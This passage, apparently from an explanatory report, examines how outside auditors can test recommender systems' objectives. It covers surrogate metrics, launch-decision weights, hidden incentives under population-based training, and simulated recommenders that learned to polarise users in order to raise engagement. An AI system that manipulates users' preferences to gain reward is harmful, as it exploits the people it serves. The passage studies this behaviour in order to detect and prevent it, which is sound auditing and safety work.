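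Comparability can fail too. In Athey and colleagues' example, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Optimisation makes this problem worse, because a recommender trained on a proxy learns to do whatever raises the proxy, and this may break the historical relationship between the proxy and the outcome. One workshop participant imagined a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it used to.

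Even if a change to the recommender affects the late outcome only through the early measures, differences in how keen users are can bias the surrogate index. Keen users visit more this week and are also more likely to still be using the service in six months, whatever the recommender does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this confounding leads analysts to overestimate long-run effects and can hide a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while retention falls.

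When the late outcome is missing from the experiment, no test on the two data sets can show whether these assumptions hold. Once a long experiment has finished, an analyst can check surrogacy by comparing the late outcomes of treated and untreated people who had the same early measures. Early opens alone would fail this check in the previous section's log, because people who did not open the app were less likely to be active later after a send than after a hold.

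### How proxies compare with long experiments

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. They built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites and used it to predict employment over nine years. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller. The nine-year average includes those six quarters, so they had to predict only the other thirty.

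*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), from Netflix, is the largest published comparison for an online platform. The surrogate index matched the two-month result on statistical significance about 95 per cent of the time. This somewhat overstates its accuracy, because about 79 per cent of the two-month results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79 per cent had a significant positive effect at two months. The index identified 65 per cent of all the changes that had such an effect. This is good enough to be useful to a product team, but two months is short for an audit of long-run effects.

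*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares index estimates of a treatment's effect with estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. But targeting customers by their revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

More recent results are mixed. In a field experiment with 200,000 users, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) finds that reminder videos raised app use by 2.07 per cent in the first period and by 0.80 to 0.97 per cent in the next six. The effect on night-time use shrank from 13.82 to 3.60 per cent over nine periods. A first-period autosurrogate would have given the right sign for both outcomes but overstated the later effect at least twofold for app use and nearly fourfold for night-time use.

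The error went the other way at the music service Pandora, where the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a 21-month experiment there, in which estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls. *Evaluating for the Long Term* reports that a simple autosurrogate is often hard to beat, but participants mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same launch decision, which is a lower standard than accurately estimating the size of the effect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the early measures as common in practice.

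An operator may defend a proxy by showing that, across its past experiments, larger short-run effects went with larger long-run ones. Chance alone can produce that pattern, because a treatment group that happens to contain more keen users will have better early and late figures even if the treatment does nothing. The auditor can ask the operator to reassign users at random to imaginary treatments and repeat the analysis, in which case any relationship that remains is noise. A better analysis splits each experiment's users into two random halves and compares the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

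The proxy should also come from experiments of the same kind as the one being evaluated. Workshop participants warned that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking changes. The index also discards variation in the late outcome that it cannot predict, so its confidence intervals are often much narrower than those of a real long-run measurement. These intervals do not account for the possibility that the surrogacy or comparability assumption is false.

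### Fifteen million users in each group

Outside auditors can rarely run such experiments, mainly because retention moves so little. For small changes, the earlier formula for the number of test accounts per group simplifies to about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the retention rate and d the change to detect. For a change of 0.05 percentage points from a rate of 60 per cent, this is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.0005², or about 15 million.

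| Change from 60% retention | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 1,500 |
| 1 percentage point | about 38,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 3.8 million |
| 0.05 percentage points | about 15 million |

The sample size needed depends on whether a gain of 0.05 per cent is relative or in percentage points. Relative to a 60 per cent rate, it is only 0.03 points, which would take about 42 million users per group to detect. Stopping early also increases the number of users needed. If only 28 per cent of a 0.05-point effect has appeared after two weeks, detecting it then takes nearly 200 million users per group.

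Large operators can reach the lower end of this range. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports a two-month experiment that Pinterest ran in 2025 with around 12 million users in each group. Operators can also reduce the number of users they need by adjusting for how active each person was before the experiment. If past activity has a 0.7 correlation with later retention, this adjustment reduces the 15 million to about 7.7 million.

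Outsiders work on a smaller scale. The browser study of Twitter had 806 participants, and two groups of 403 could reliably detect only a change of about 10 percentage points. Test accounts can't show whether people would return to the app, because a script returns when its author programs it to. Outsiders also can't assign users to a different ranking on the company's servers. They could ask a random half of 3,000 volunteers to switch off all notifications for three months, which would detect a 5-point change in retention if everyone complied. But this would measure the effect of having notifications at all, not the effect of how the system chooses them.

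Most auditors will realistically have to use results from experiments that the operator has already run. They should ask for the effect in each week, reported separately for occasional and heavy users and counting everyone originally assigned to each group. They also need a dated list of what changed in each group, and the experiments that the operator stopped early.

### From an effect to an objective

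A holdout compares the effects of two policies but does not reveal the reward that either one optimises. The invented system's myopic and far-sighted rewards lead to the same sending rates, so a holdout would give the same result for both, however long it ran.

Long-run results do not establish whether a recommender has a long-run objective. A system trained only on immediate satisfaction might also keep people coming back, and one of LinkedIn's learned policies lost weekly users even though its reward counted visits. Facebook's year-long notification experiment shows that somebody at the company was willing to wait for a late result, but a person can use that result to choose between models trained on clicks.

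To infer the objective from effects, the auditor again needs cases with the same early effect but different late effects, which long experiments can supply. In another invented case, the operator withholds a different kind of notification from each of four groups for six months, while a fifth group still receives every kind. Detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points takes about 420,000 users per group. The table gives the effect of each kind of notification and how often the system sends it when it could.

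| Kind of notification | Effect of a send on next-day opens | Effect of the kind on activity after six months | How often the system sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from a friend | +0.20 | +0.3 points | 85% |
| Event reminder | +0.05 | +0.3 points | 41% |
| Trending post | +0.20 | −0.3 points | 84% |
| Suggested contact | +0.05 | −0.3 points | 40% |

The sending rates follow next-day opens and hardly vary with the late effect. The fifth group got trending posts only when the system selected them, so the system's own selections caused the lost activity. This is evidence against the claim that the system maximises activity after six months, if its training data contained enough information to learn the late effects. If it didn't, the auditor can ask the operator to retrain the system with the new results and check whether it sends fewer trending posts.

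The opposite pattern, with high rates for messages and event reminders and low rates for trending posts and suggested contacts, would support the operator's claim but would not settle it, because a fixed penalty on the last two would produce the same rates. To separate these explanations, the auditor would need to check whether the system sends trending posts with a good late effect, such as posts about a user's own town, more often than other trending posts.

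## Objectives that enter through tuning and launch decisions

A team that trains its notification model only on clicks can still end up with a system that favours retention if it keeps only the versions that brought people back. The long-run objective is then in the selection criterion, so an auditor will not find it by reading the training code.

Suppose the hypothetical operator trains its model at γ = 0 to maximise next-day opens minus a penalty for each send. Nobody knows the right penalty, so the team tries several and keeps the version whose users make the most visits during a test.

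| Charge per send | What the model does | Visits per user in a one-day test | Visits per user per day in a long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Sends to everyone | 0.370 | 0.320 |
| Between 0.10 and 0.20 | Sends to fresh users, holds for tired ones | 0.327 | 0.329 |
| Above 0.20 | Holds for everyone | 0.213 | 0.260 |

The team would select the lowest charge after a one-day test and the middle charge after a long one. If the team counts all visits since the start of the test, the two leading versions are tied after six days, so the middle charge wins only if the test runs for about a week or longer. The winning model has a one-day horizon, but it makes the same choices as the best policy at γ = 0.9.

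The difference appears when conditions change. If notifications stop tiring people and the operator only retrains the model, the charge stays the same and the model keeps withholding notifications from tired users. If the team also repeats its long tests, a charge below 0.10 now performs best and the system starts sending to those users, as a far-sighted one would. An auditor who asks for retraining under new conditions should therefore also ask for retuning. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat was an agent only when considered together with its designers, and the same may be true of this model and its launch team.

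Wang and colleagues describe how Pinterest tunes the weights outside its ranking model with retention in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that repeated retraining and tuning might push even systems trained on short-term metrics towards long-term strategies, including manipulative ones, that raise a company's profits.

### Incentives that stay hidden until something selects for them

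Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small artificial tasks to study when this happens. Their motivating example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience until the people who remain are easy to predict. They call any change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in the data it later receives "auto-induced distributional shift".

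They call an incentive present when a behaviour would raise performance. They call it revealed when a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden when it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the invented system, an incentive to leave tired users alone is present if performance is measured by visits over several weeks. It is hidden from the γ = 0 model but revealed when the team uses long tests to choose a charge. The team may still fail to pursue it, for instance if its tests are too small to tell the versions apart.

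A learner's failure to pursue an incentive is thus poor evidence that the incentive is hidden from it. To address this, Krueger and colleagues designed two tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, the programmers' term for a check on one small piece of code.

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and tries to minimise its squared error. The best prediction for the present step is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts the extra error now to reduce the error at the next step.

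In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. The table gives the agent's reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step, so cooperating earns more discounted reward at any discount factor above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should defect every time, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. A myopic system is not supposed to cooperate here because that means giving up reward now for a better position later. A recommender makes the same trade when it holds back a notification from a tired user.

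The ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it scores the learners, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learning within each interval is the inner loop, and the scoring and copying form the outer loop. The rewards did not change, and in the prisoner's dilemma the inner loop still had γ = 0. Yet large populations with short intervals often failed both tests. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

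Failures occurred even at T = 1, when the outer loop uses only one reward and so cannot be adding up later ones. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the outer loop scores it. To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon, they ran two control experiments. One replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard learning method, to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation then appeared only when T was above 1.

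The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, which here amounts to averaging the rewards that followed each action. If both previous moves were equally likely, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the agent explored at random only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher average, so it mostly repeated itself. Its average for cooperating therefore came largely from steps after cooperation, which earn 0, and its average for defecting from steps after defection, which earn −½. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

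The appendix gives a lower figure of 10 runs in 30, and only after Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Where cooperation took hold, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The result shows that a learner with γ = 0 can behave non-myopically, but this rate does not indicate how often a deployed recommender would do so.

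An auditor who finds γ = 0 in a settings file should also ask how the deployed version was chosen from the trained ones, and whether the training data depend on the system's earlier recommendations.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop no longer credits the learner that cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and T = 1. The remedy also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperating.

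The same rotation would change which version the invented operator launches. Suppose it compares "send to everyone" with "send to fresh users, hold for tired ones", and two groups of users swap versions every day. Sending to everyone looks much better, with 0.392 visits per user per day against 0.260, because it always receives users whom the other version left rested. In a long test without swapping, it gets slightly fewer visits, 0.320 against 0.329. Swapping removes the incentive to influence users' later behaviour, even in ways they would welcome. A gap between the two kinds of test is a sign to an auditor that one day's treatment affects the next day's results.

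Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the user clicked on something. Users of that type then became more or less loyal to the site depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic grew. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In the version with population-based training, 20 recommenders ran in parallel, and every ten steps the outer loop replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate.

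Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and it increased the overall change in interests. A more accurate recommender might change its audience anyway, because loyalty depends on how well the top article suits the user. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy therefore gives better evidence of an extra incentive. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary learning below 60 per cent accuracy and more change above it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive.

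Krueger and colleagues built the shifts in loyalty and interest into the simulation, so it cannot show that real users change in this way. The results also depended on a roughly even mix of users at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shifts under population-based training and mainly hampered learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender that suits one copy's audience may not suit the next.

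### How much a launch team can select for

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the period that designers call an episode from the period over which training actually pressures the model to optimise. The two can differ when an outer loop, such as tuning, scores later results. Pinterest's main reward, for example, ends with the session, but the retention metrics that guide its tuning cover a longer period.

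Carlsmith doubts that outer loops matter much for his own question, whether advanced AI systems will acquire long-range goals. He counts researchers keeping whatever works best as one such loop, but thinks its effect is small enough to ignore compared with that of gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step.

How much launch decisions can shape a recommender probably depends on the part of the system. A decision to keep or drop a version carries at most one bit of information, so the 10,000 experiments that a large platform might run in a year carry at most 10,000 bits, and far fewer because the results are noisy. That is not enough to shape the millions of parameters in a prediction model one by one. It could be more than enough to shape X's 30 ranking weights, which take only about 300 bits to specify to one part in a thousand. Auditors should therefore expect launch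 decisions to have the most influence on weights, charges, thresholds and daily limits.

Selection also has limits that planning does not. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 stamp-collecting systems and an outer loop that copies the best 50 over the worst 50 every 50 days. It concludes that this loop selects for collecting stamps over all days. A reader objects that the loop would produce a system that repeats behaviour that used to bring in stamps, not one that works out the long-run effect of each action. The myopic notification model with a well-chosen penalty fits the reader's description. It produces good results for later visits until conditions change, and then it needs new tests.

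An outer loop also has its own horizon. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, point out that population-based training is greedy because it favours learners that improve quickly, which can make the final result worse. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that PB2, a variant designed to explore settings better, consistently fell behind plain random search in the long run. Both papers study progress during training rather than users' later behaviour, but the same problem arises when a team compares versions on live users. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, short intervals encouraged far-sighted behaviour because the benefit of cooperating arrived one step later. If the benefit arrives after three months, a team that picks a version every fortnight will usually miss it.

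### Estimating the weights behind past launches

Past launches contain evidence about the selection criterion even if nobody wrote it down. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, represents each experiment by its effects on two metrics, which turns the choice of launch criteria into a choice of trade-off between them. Suppose the invented operator launches a change whenever

change in next-day opens + r × change in activity after 28 days > 0

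Here r is the number of percentage points of opens the operator would give up for one point of later activity. An auditor who knows the metric changes and the decisions can infer r.

| Experiment | Next-day opens, points | Activity after 28 days, points | Decision | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.2 | Launched | Nothing, if r is positive |
| B | −0.5 | −0.1 | Rejected | Nothing, if r is positive |
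| C | +0.9 | −0.1 | Launched | r is below 9 |
| D | +0.6 | −0.2 | Rejected | r is above 3 |
| E | −0.4 | +0.1 | Launched | r is above 4 |
| F | −0.7 | +0.1 | Rejected | r is below 7 |

Only the experiments in which the metrics conflict narrow down r, and they limit it to between 4 and 7. An operator that cared only about opens would have launched D and rejected E, and one that cared only about later activity would have rejected C and launched F.

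Experiments without a conflict still help show how large a gain the operator requires. If every launch must gain at least 0.1 to justify maintaining new code, the same six decisions imply that r is between 5 and 8. Small improvements that the operator turned down would reveal such a minimum.

The Twitter experiment lets us roughly estimate how O'Brien and colleagues weighed daily users against open rate. They preferred the version that improved every measure to the one that sent everything, giving up 0.30 points of daily users for 23.5 points of open rate. They also passed over the policy with the highest open rate, which meant giving up 6.7 points of open rate for 0.42 points of daily users. If only these two metrics mattered, they valued a point of daily users at between about 16 and 78 points of open rate. That range is wide, and they also considered other measures.

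With hundreds of experiments, some decisions will contradict any fixed r. The auditor can then fit a logistic regression, which allows for exceptions:

probability of launch = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + w₁ × change in opens + w₂ × change in later activity))

The estimate of r is w₂ ÷ w₁, and a reflects the bar. An auditor can add more metrics, but each needs experiments in which it conflicts with the others. If time spent and daily users always moved together, no amount of data would separate their weights. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a real platform's launch decisions.

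### When the estimate reflects noise

A low implied weight on retention may mean only that the operator measures retention imprecisely. Suppose the true effects of its experiments on later activity average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and that each test has a standard error of 0.10. The best estimate of a true effect is then 0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2 times the measured one. For opens, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.1, the factor is 0.96. If effects on the two metrics are unrelated, an operator that values a point of later activity at 10 points of opens should value a measured point at about 2. A record that implies r = 2 could therefore come from this operator, or from one that takes the measurements at face value and values a point of later activity at only 2 points of opens.

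*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives the best weights for combining proxies with a "north star", the outcome that a company ultimately wants to improve. The north star should get more weight in larger tests, and less when true effects on the proxy track those on the north star more closely. In an example based on 15 experiments, the north star is plays and the proxy is clicks. With fewer than about two million users per group, the best rule is to decide on clicks alone.

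Ranking weights are ambiguous in the same way. Milli and colleagues prove that if content producers do not adapt to the weights, the weight on a behaviour that is best for users is proportional to how well the behaviour indicates value, divided by the variance of its prediction. If a like indicates value three times as well as a click but its prediction has nine times the variance, the click should get three times the weight. An auditor who read the weights as priorities would wrongly conclude that the operator preferred clicks to likes.

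The auditor also needs to know which figures the decision-makers saw. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) studies a part of Amazon's service whose owner aims to raise one metric while protecting another. In May 2024 the owner updated the launch criteria and began to score tests and decide launches by posterior means, which shrink noisy estimates as in the calculation above. Fitting one set of weights to decisions from before and after that date would mix two criteria. *Rewarding Noise* argues that such a change also encourages teams to run fewer, more precise and more ambitious tests, so the kinds of experiment in the record may differ before and after it. The auditor should use the results available on the day of each decision, because later results may include effects that nobody knew about then.

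### Missing reasons and missing experiments

The estimated weights can be distorted if the record omits some of the operator's reasons. Suppose the operator also cares about advertising revenue, and its true weights are 1 for opens, 6 for later activity and 2 for revenue. The auditor has no revenue figures, and each extra point of opens tends to bring half a point of revenue. If revenue is not separately related to later activity, opens will seem to have a weight of about 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The estimate of r then falls from 6 to 3, so the operator appears to care half as much about later activity, relative to opens, as it actually does.

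Launch memos can help identify such reasons, especially if they were written before the results were known. A memo written afterwards may only justify a decision already made on other grounds. Legal risk, a partner's demands or a manager's attachment to a project may not appear in any memo, so the auditor should ask the people involved about decisions that the fitted weights fail to predict.

Selective reporting is harder to correct. If the invented operator withholds experiments C and F, the remaining four show only that r is above 4. Nothing in those four records would look wrong, and they would be consistent with an operator that puts later activity above everything else, because C and F were the two cases in which the operator accepted a loss of later activity or turned down a gain in it.

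The auditor should therefore take the list of experiments from the software that assigned users to groups, not from a team's summary of its launches. Gaps in the numbering may point to missing tests. The list should also show repeated tests, since a team that repeats a test until the result is favourable will appear to have launched only improvements.

Some operators write down their launch criteria. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared several launch rules by the total gain each would have produced in its north star metric across past tests. One rule was to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in a proxy metric. The comparison led Netflix to adopt a new proxy, a weighted sum of other metrics, which it had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper. When a rule is written down, an auditor can compare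 the launches it would have approved with what the company did, and should look most closely at the exceptions.

The weights in such a composite metric do not necessarily reflect the company's priorities either. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) fits weights to past experiments so that a combined metric detects differences as reliably as possible. The evidence on which version was better comes from repeated tests, long-term holdouts and experiments that deliberately made the product worse. A metric may get a high weight because it responds quickly and predictably, regardless of how important it is to the company.

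### Goals and complaints in internal documents

Internal documents may name the metrics that an estimate should include, as the leaked TikTok document did with retention and time spent. Such documents show what staff were told to aim for, but to learn how TikTok weighed the two metrics, an auditor would need to see its decisions about changes that raised one and lowered the other.

A metric's effects can differ from its name, as with Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights, which was part of a move to a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Milli and colleagues recount a warning from Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, that the new weights were helping divisive content to spread and so encouraging publishers to make more of it. According to leaked Facebook documents, research in the EU found that political parties felt forced into more negative messages, which then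 led them towards more extreme policies.

These documents are evidence of what people at the company had heard, but they do not show that the company wanted more division. Unintended side effects can be good or bad. When Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook to choose weights for user value, the weights also reduced misinformation, though the researchers had not targeted it.

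Facebook's decisions after the complaints would be better evidence of what it was willing to trade. Suppose staff had proposed a lower weight on comments, and a test had found 5 per cent fewer toxic posts and 0.1 per cent fewer sessions. If the company rejected the proposal only because of the lost sessions, it valued those sessions more than the cut in toxic posts.

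## Testing whether a system gains by changing its users

A recommender can bring people back more often by getting better at giving them what they want, or by changing what they want so that they are easier to bring back. The first clearly fits the operator's claim to serve users' long-term interest, but whether the second does depends on the change. An audit therefore has to determine which of the two increases the system's reward, and a rise in retention isn't enough to tell because either could cause it.

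Suppose the invented system sends everyone one notification a day, and ignore tiredness. The notification is either news of a friend or a celebrity rumour. Casual readers visit with probability 0.4 after news of a friend and 0.3 after a rumour. Each rumour has a 10 per cent chance of permanently turning a casual reader into a rumour follower. A follower visits with probability 0.6 after a rumour and 0.2 after news of a friend.

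| Version | What it sends to people who start as casual readers | Visits over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Ordinary news of friends | 11.2 |
| Better selection | News of the friends each user cares about most, which raises the chance of a visit to 0.5 | 14.0 |
| Rumours | A rumour every day | 14.0 |

A 28-day experiment could not distinguish the last two versions, but a post-period like the one in Google's advertising studies would separate them. Once both groups returned to ordinary news of friends, the better-selection group would visit with probability 0.4 and the rumour group, by then about 95 per cent followers, with probability 0.21. This difference would show only that the rumours changed people, since a system whose training gave it no credit for the change could have caused it by accident.

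In this example, the change increases total reward if the horizon is long enough. A rumour reduces visits by 0.1 today but has a 10 per cent chance of adding 0.2 visits on every later day, so it increases total discounted reward at any discount factor above about 0.83. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a similar result for simple models with a one-way change. If a person yields more reward per step after the change than they could on average without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile for the system. Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but can create others. For example, a system that counts only today's clicks is rewarded for showing clickbait, even though it loses users' trust later.

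### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions or preferences as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They start from a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show causal links between decisions, rewards and other variables.

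A diagram containing only recommendations, recorded behaviour and rewards leaves something out. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for a person's actual interests. Interests affect later clicks, and recommendations may affect interests, which creates a path to reward:

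recommendation → interests → later clicks → reward

Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. A policy "exploits" tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests. An auditor can judge learnability from the set-up, but needs a second policy for comparison to judge exploitation.

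Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to test whether a learner would exploit the path. It gives each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a click probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing articles. The recommender is trained by Q-learning with γ = 0.999, and its inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked.

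The recommender's policy for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it showed centrist and left-wing ones, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the users had by then come to like more. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. Centrists, who could not be polarised in the simulation, got articles that matched their initial preferences. The recommender used the same strategies on four kinds of user that were absent from its training.

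The growth factor determines how much the system can gain by changing its users. If it were always 1.1, thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks from the strong-left user, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring about 18. With eight or fewer articles left to show, starting with right-wing articles would never increase total clicks.

A crude alternative to the recommender that tampered with users earned similar rewards in the simulation. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever had the best click rate. It must have polarised some users too, though not systematically, since about a third of its random choices came from the opposing side. An auditor who looked only at total clicks would have seen little difference between the two recommenders, yet repeated training runs converged on the one that tampered.

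Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated all of these users and built the polarising effect into them. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so that it would find the tampering strategy if that was the best one. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a good enough learner will learn to change users if doing so increases its reward. It is not evidence that people react to opposing views in this way, or that any deployed feed has learned such a strategy.

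### Predicting a shift before launch

An auditor of a real system doesn't know how its users' preferences respond to recommendations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose to learn this from ordinary interaction records, which list the items each user saw at each step and the one they picked.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences.
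2. An assumed choice rule converts those preferences into a probability of picking each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones.
3. To try out a policy that nobody has deployed, the analyst lets it choose a list, draws a simulated pick from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the predicted course of preferences under the new policy.

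Earlier recommenders may already have shifted existing users' preferences, which would hide part of the effect. For these users, the analyst uses another model to infer initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulates the new policy starting from those preferences.

The choice rule is the weakest part of the method. Without one, an operator cannot use the records to separate what people like from how they choose. Even with one, different distributions of preferences can imply the same picks. In the simulations, a wrong rule led to worse predictions of picks, and an operator could check for that in real data. The method also needs records from varied past policies, because a new policy may produce histories unlike any in the training data.

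An auditor still needs a baseline to compare a predicted shift with. Carroll and colleagues use two "safe" baselines: a user's initial preferences, and the preferences the same user would develop under random recommendations. They then ask how much the user would value the items they picked under the new policy if they had the baseline preferences. If a feed has made someone enthusiastic about material they would otherwise have found worthless, engagement is high but the baseline scores are low.

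The test used simulated users whose true preferences were known. In the table, "long-horizon" policies are trained with reinforcement learning, and penalised training maximises the sum of all three scores instead of the first alone.

| Training | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
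| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy had the most engagement and by far the worst baseline scores. It drove users' preferences towards one spot, and the myopic policy did the same to a lesser degree. The penalised policies have higher sums partly because they were trained on the sum, so the individual columns are more informative than the sums. The penalty reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but few operators would consider a loss of that size slight.

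Those scores use the users' true preferences. An auditor would have only the learned user model, which gave the unpenalised long-horizon policy a score of 2.05 relative to random recommendations, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but its estimate was too high for the policy that most needed flagging. These results, too, come only from simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which a system could gain by steering preferences, because users became more predictable in some regions.

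### Cutting the path through the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The paper's objective gives the system credit for every effect of an action on reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

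Let a be the action under consideration, and Z(a) the course that users' tastes would take after it. Ordinary training maximises the reward U(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The system gets credit for what a does while tastes develop as they would have under ā.

In the invented system at γ = 0.9, sending a casual reader rumours every day is worth 4.42 discounted visits and sending news of friends is worth 4.00, so ordinary training favours rumours. If the calculation holds the reader's tastes fixed, rumours are worth only 3.00 and the system sends news of friends. It still sends rumours to people who are already followers, because they respond to them.

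Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent whose objective is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the shorter route, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the longer route, but uses the shorter one if the person has fallen in for some other reason.

The designer can set the default by simulating how tastes would develop under a trusted policy, by using a simple rule for how they usually develop, or by freezing them at their current value. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the system to influence their loyalty to the site. Each method slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, with comparable accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty.

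The drift still did not stop, because readers in that simulation grow keener on whatever they see. Even random recommendations moved them somewhat, and accurate ones moved them more. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to prove this for a real system.

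### Training with and without the path

Path-specific objectives were designed for building safer systems, but they also supply the missing comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor and the operator agree which features of users count as tastes or habits, and choose a default for how these develop.
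2. The operator fits a user model to its logs, preferably including some randomised decisions.
3. It retrains the system on simulated users with the deployed reward, discount factor and learning method, several times with different random seeds.
4. It does the same again with one change, so that tastes follow the default whatever the system sends.
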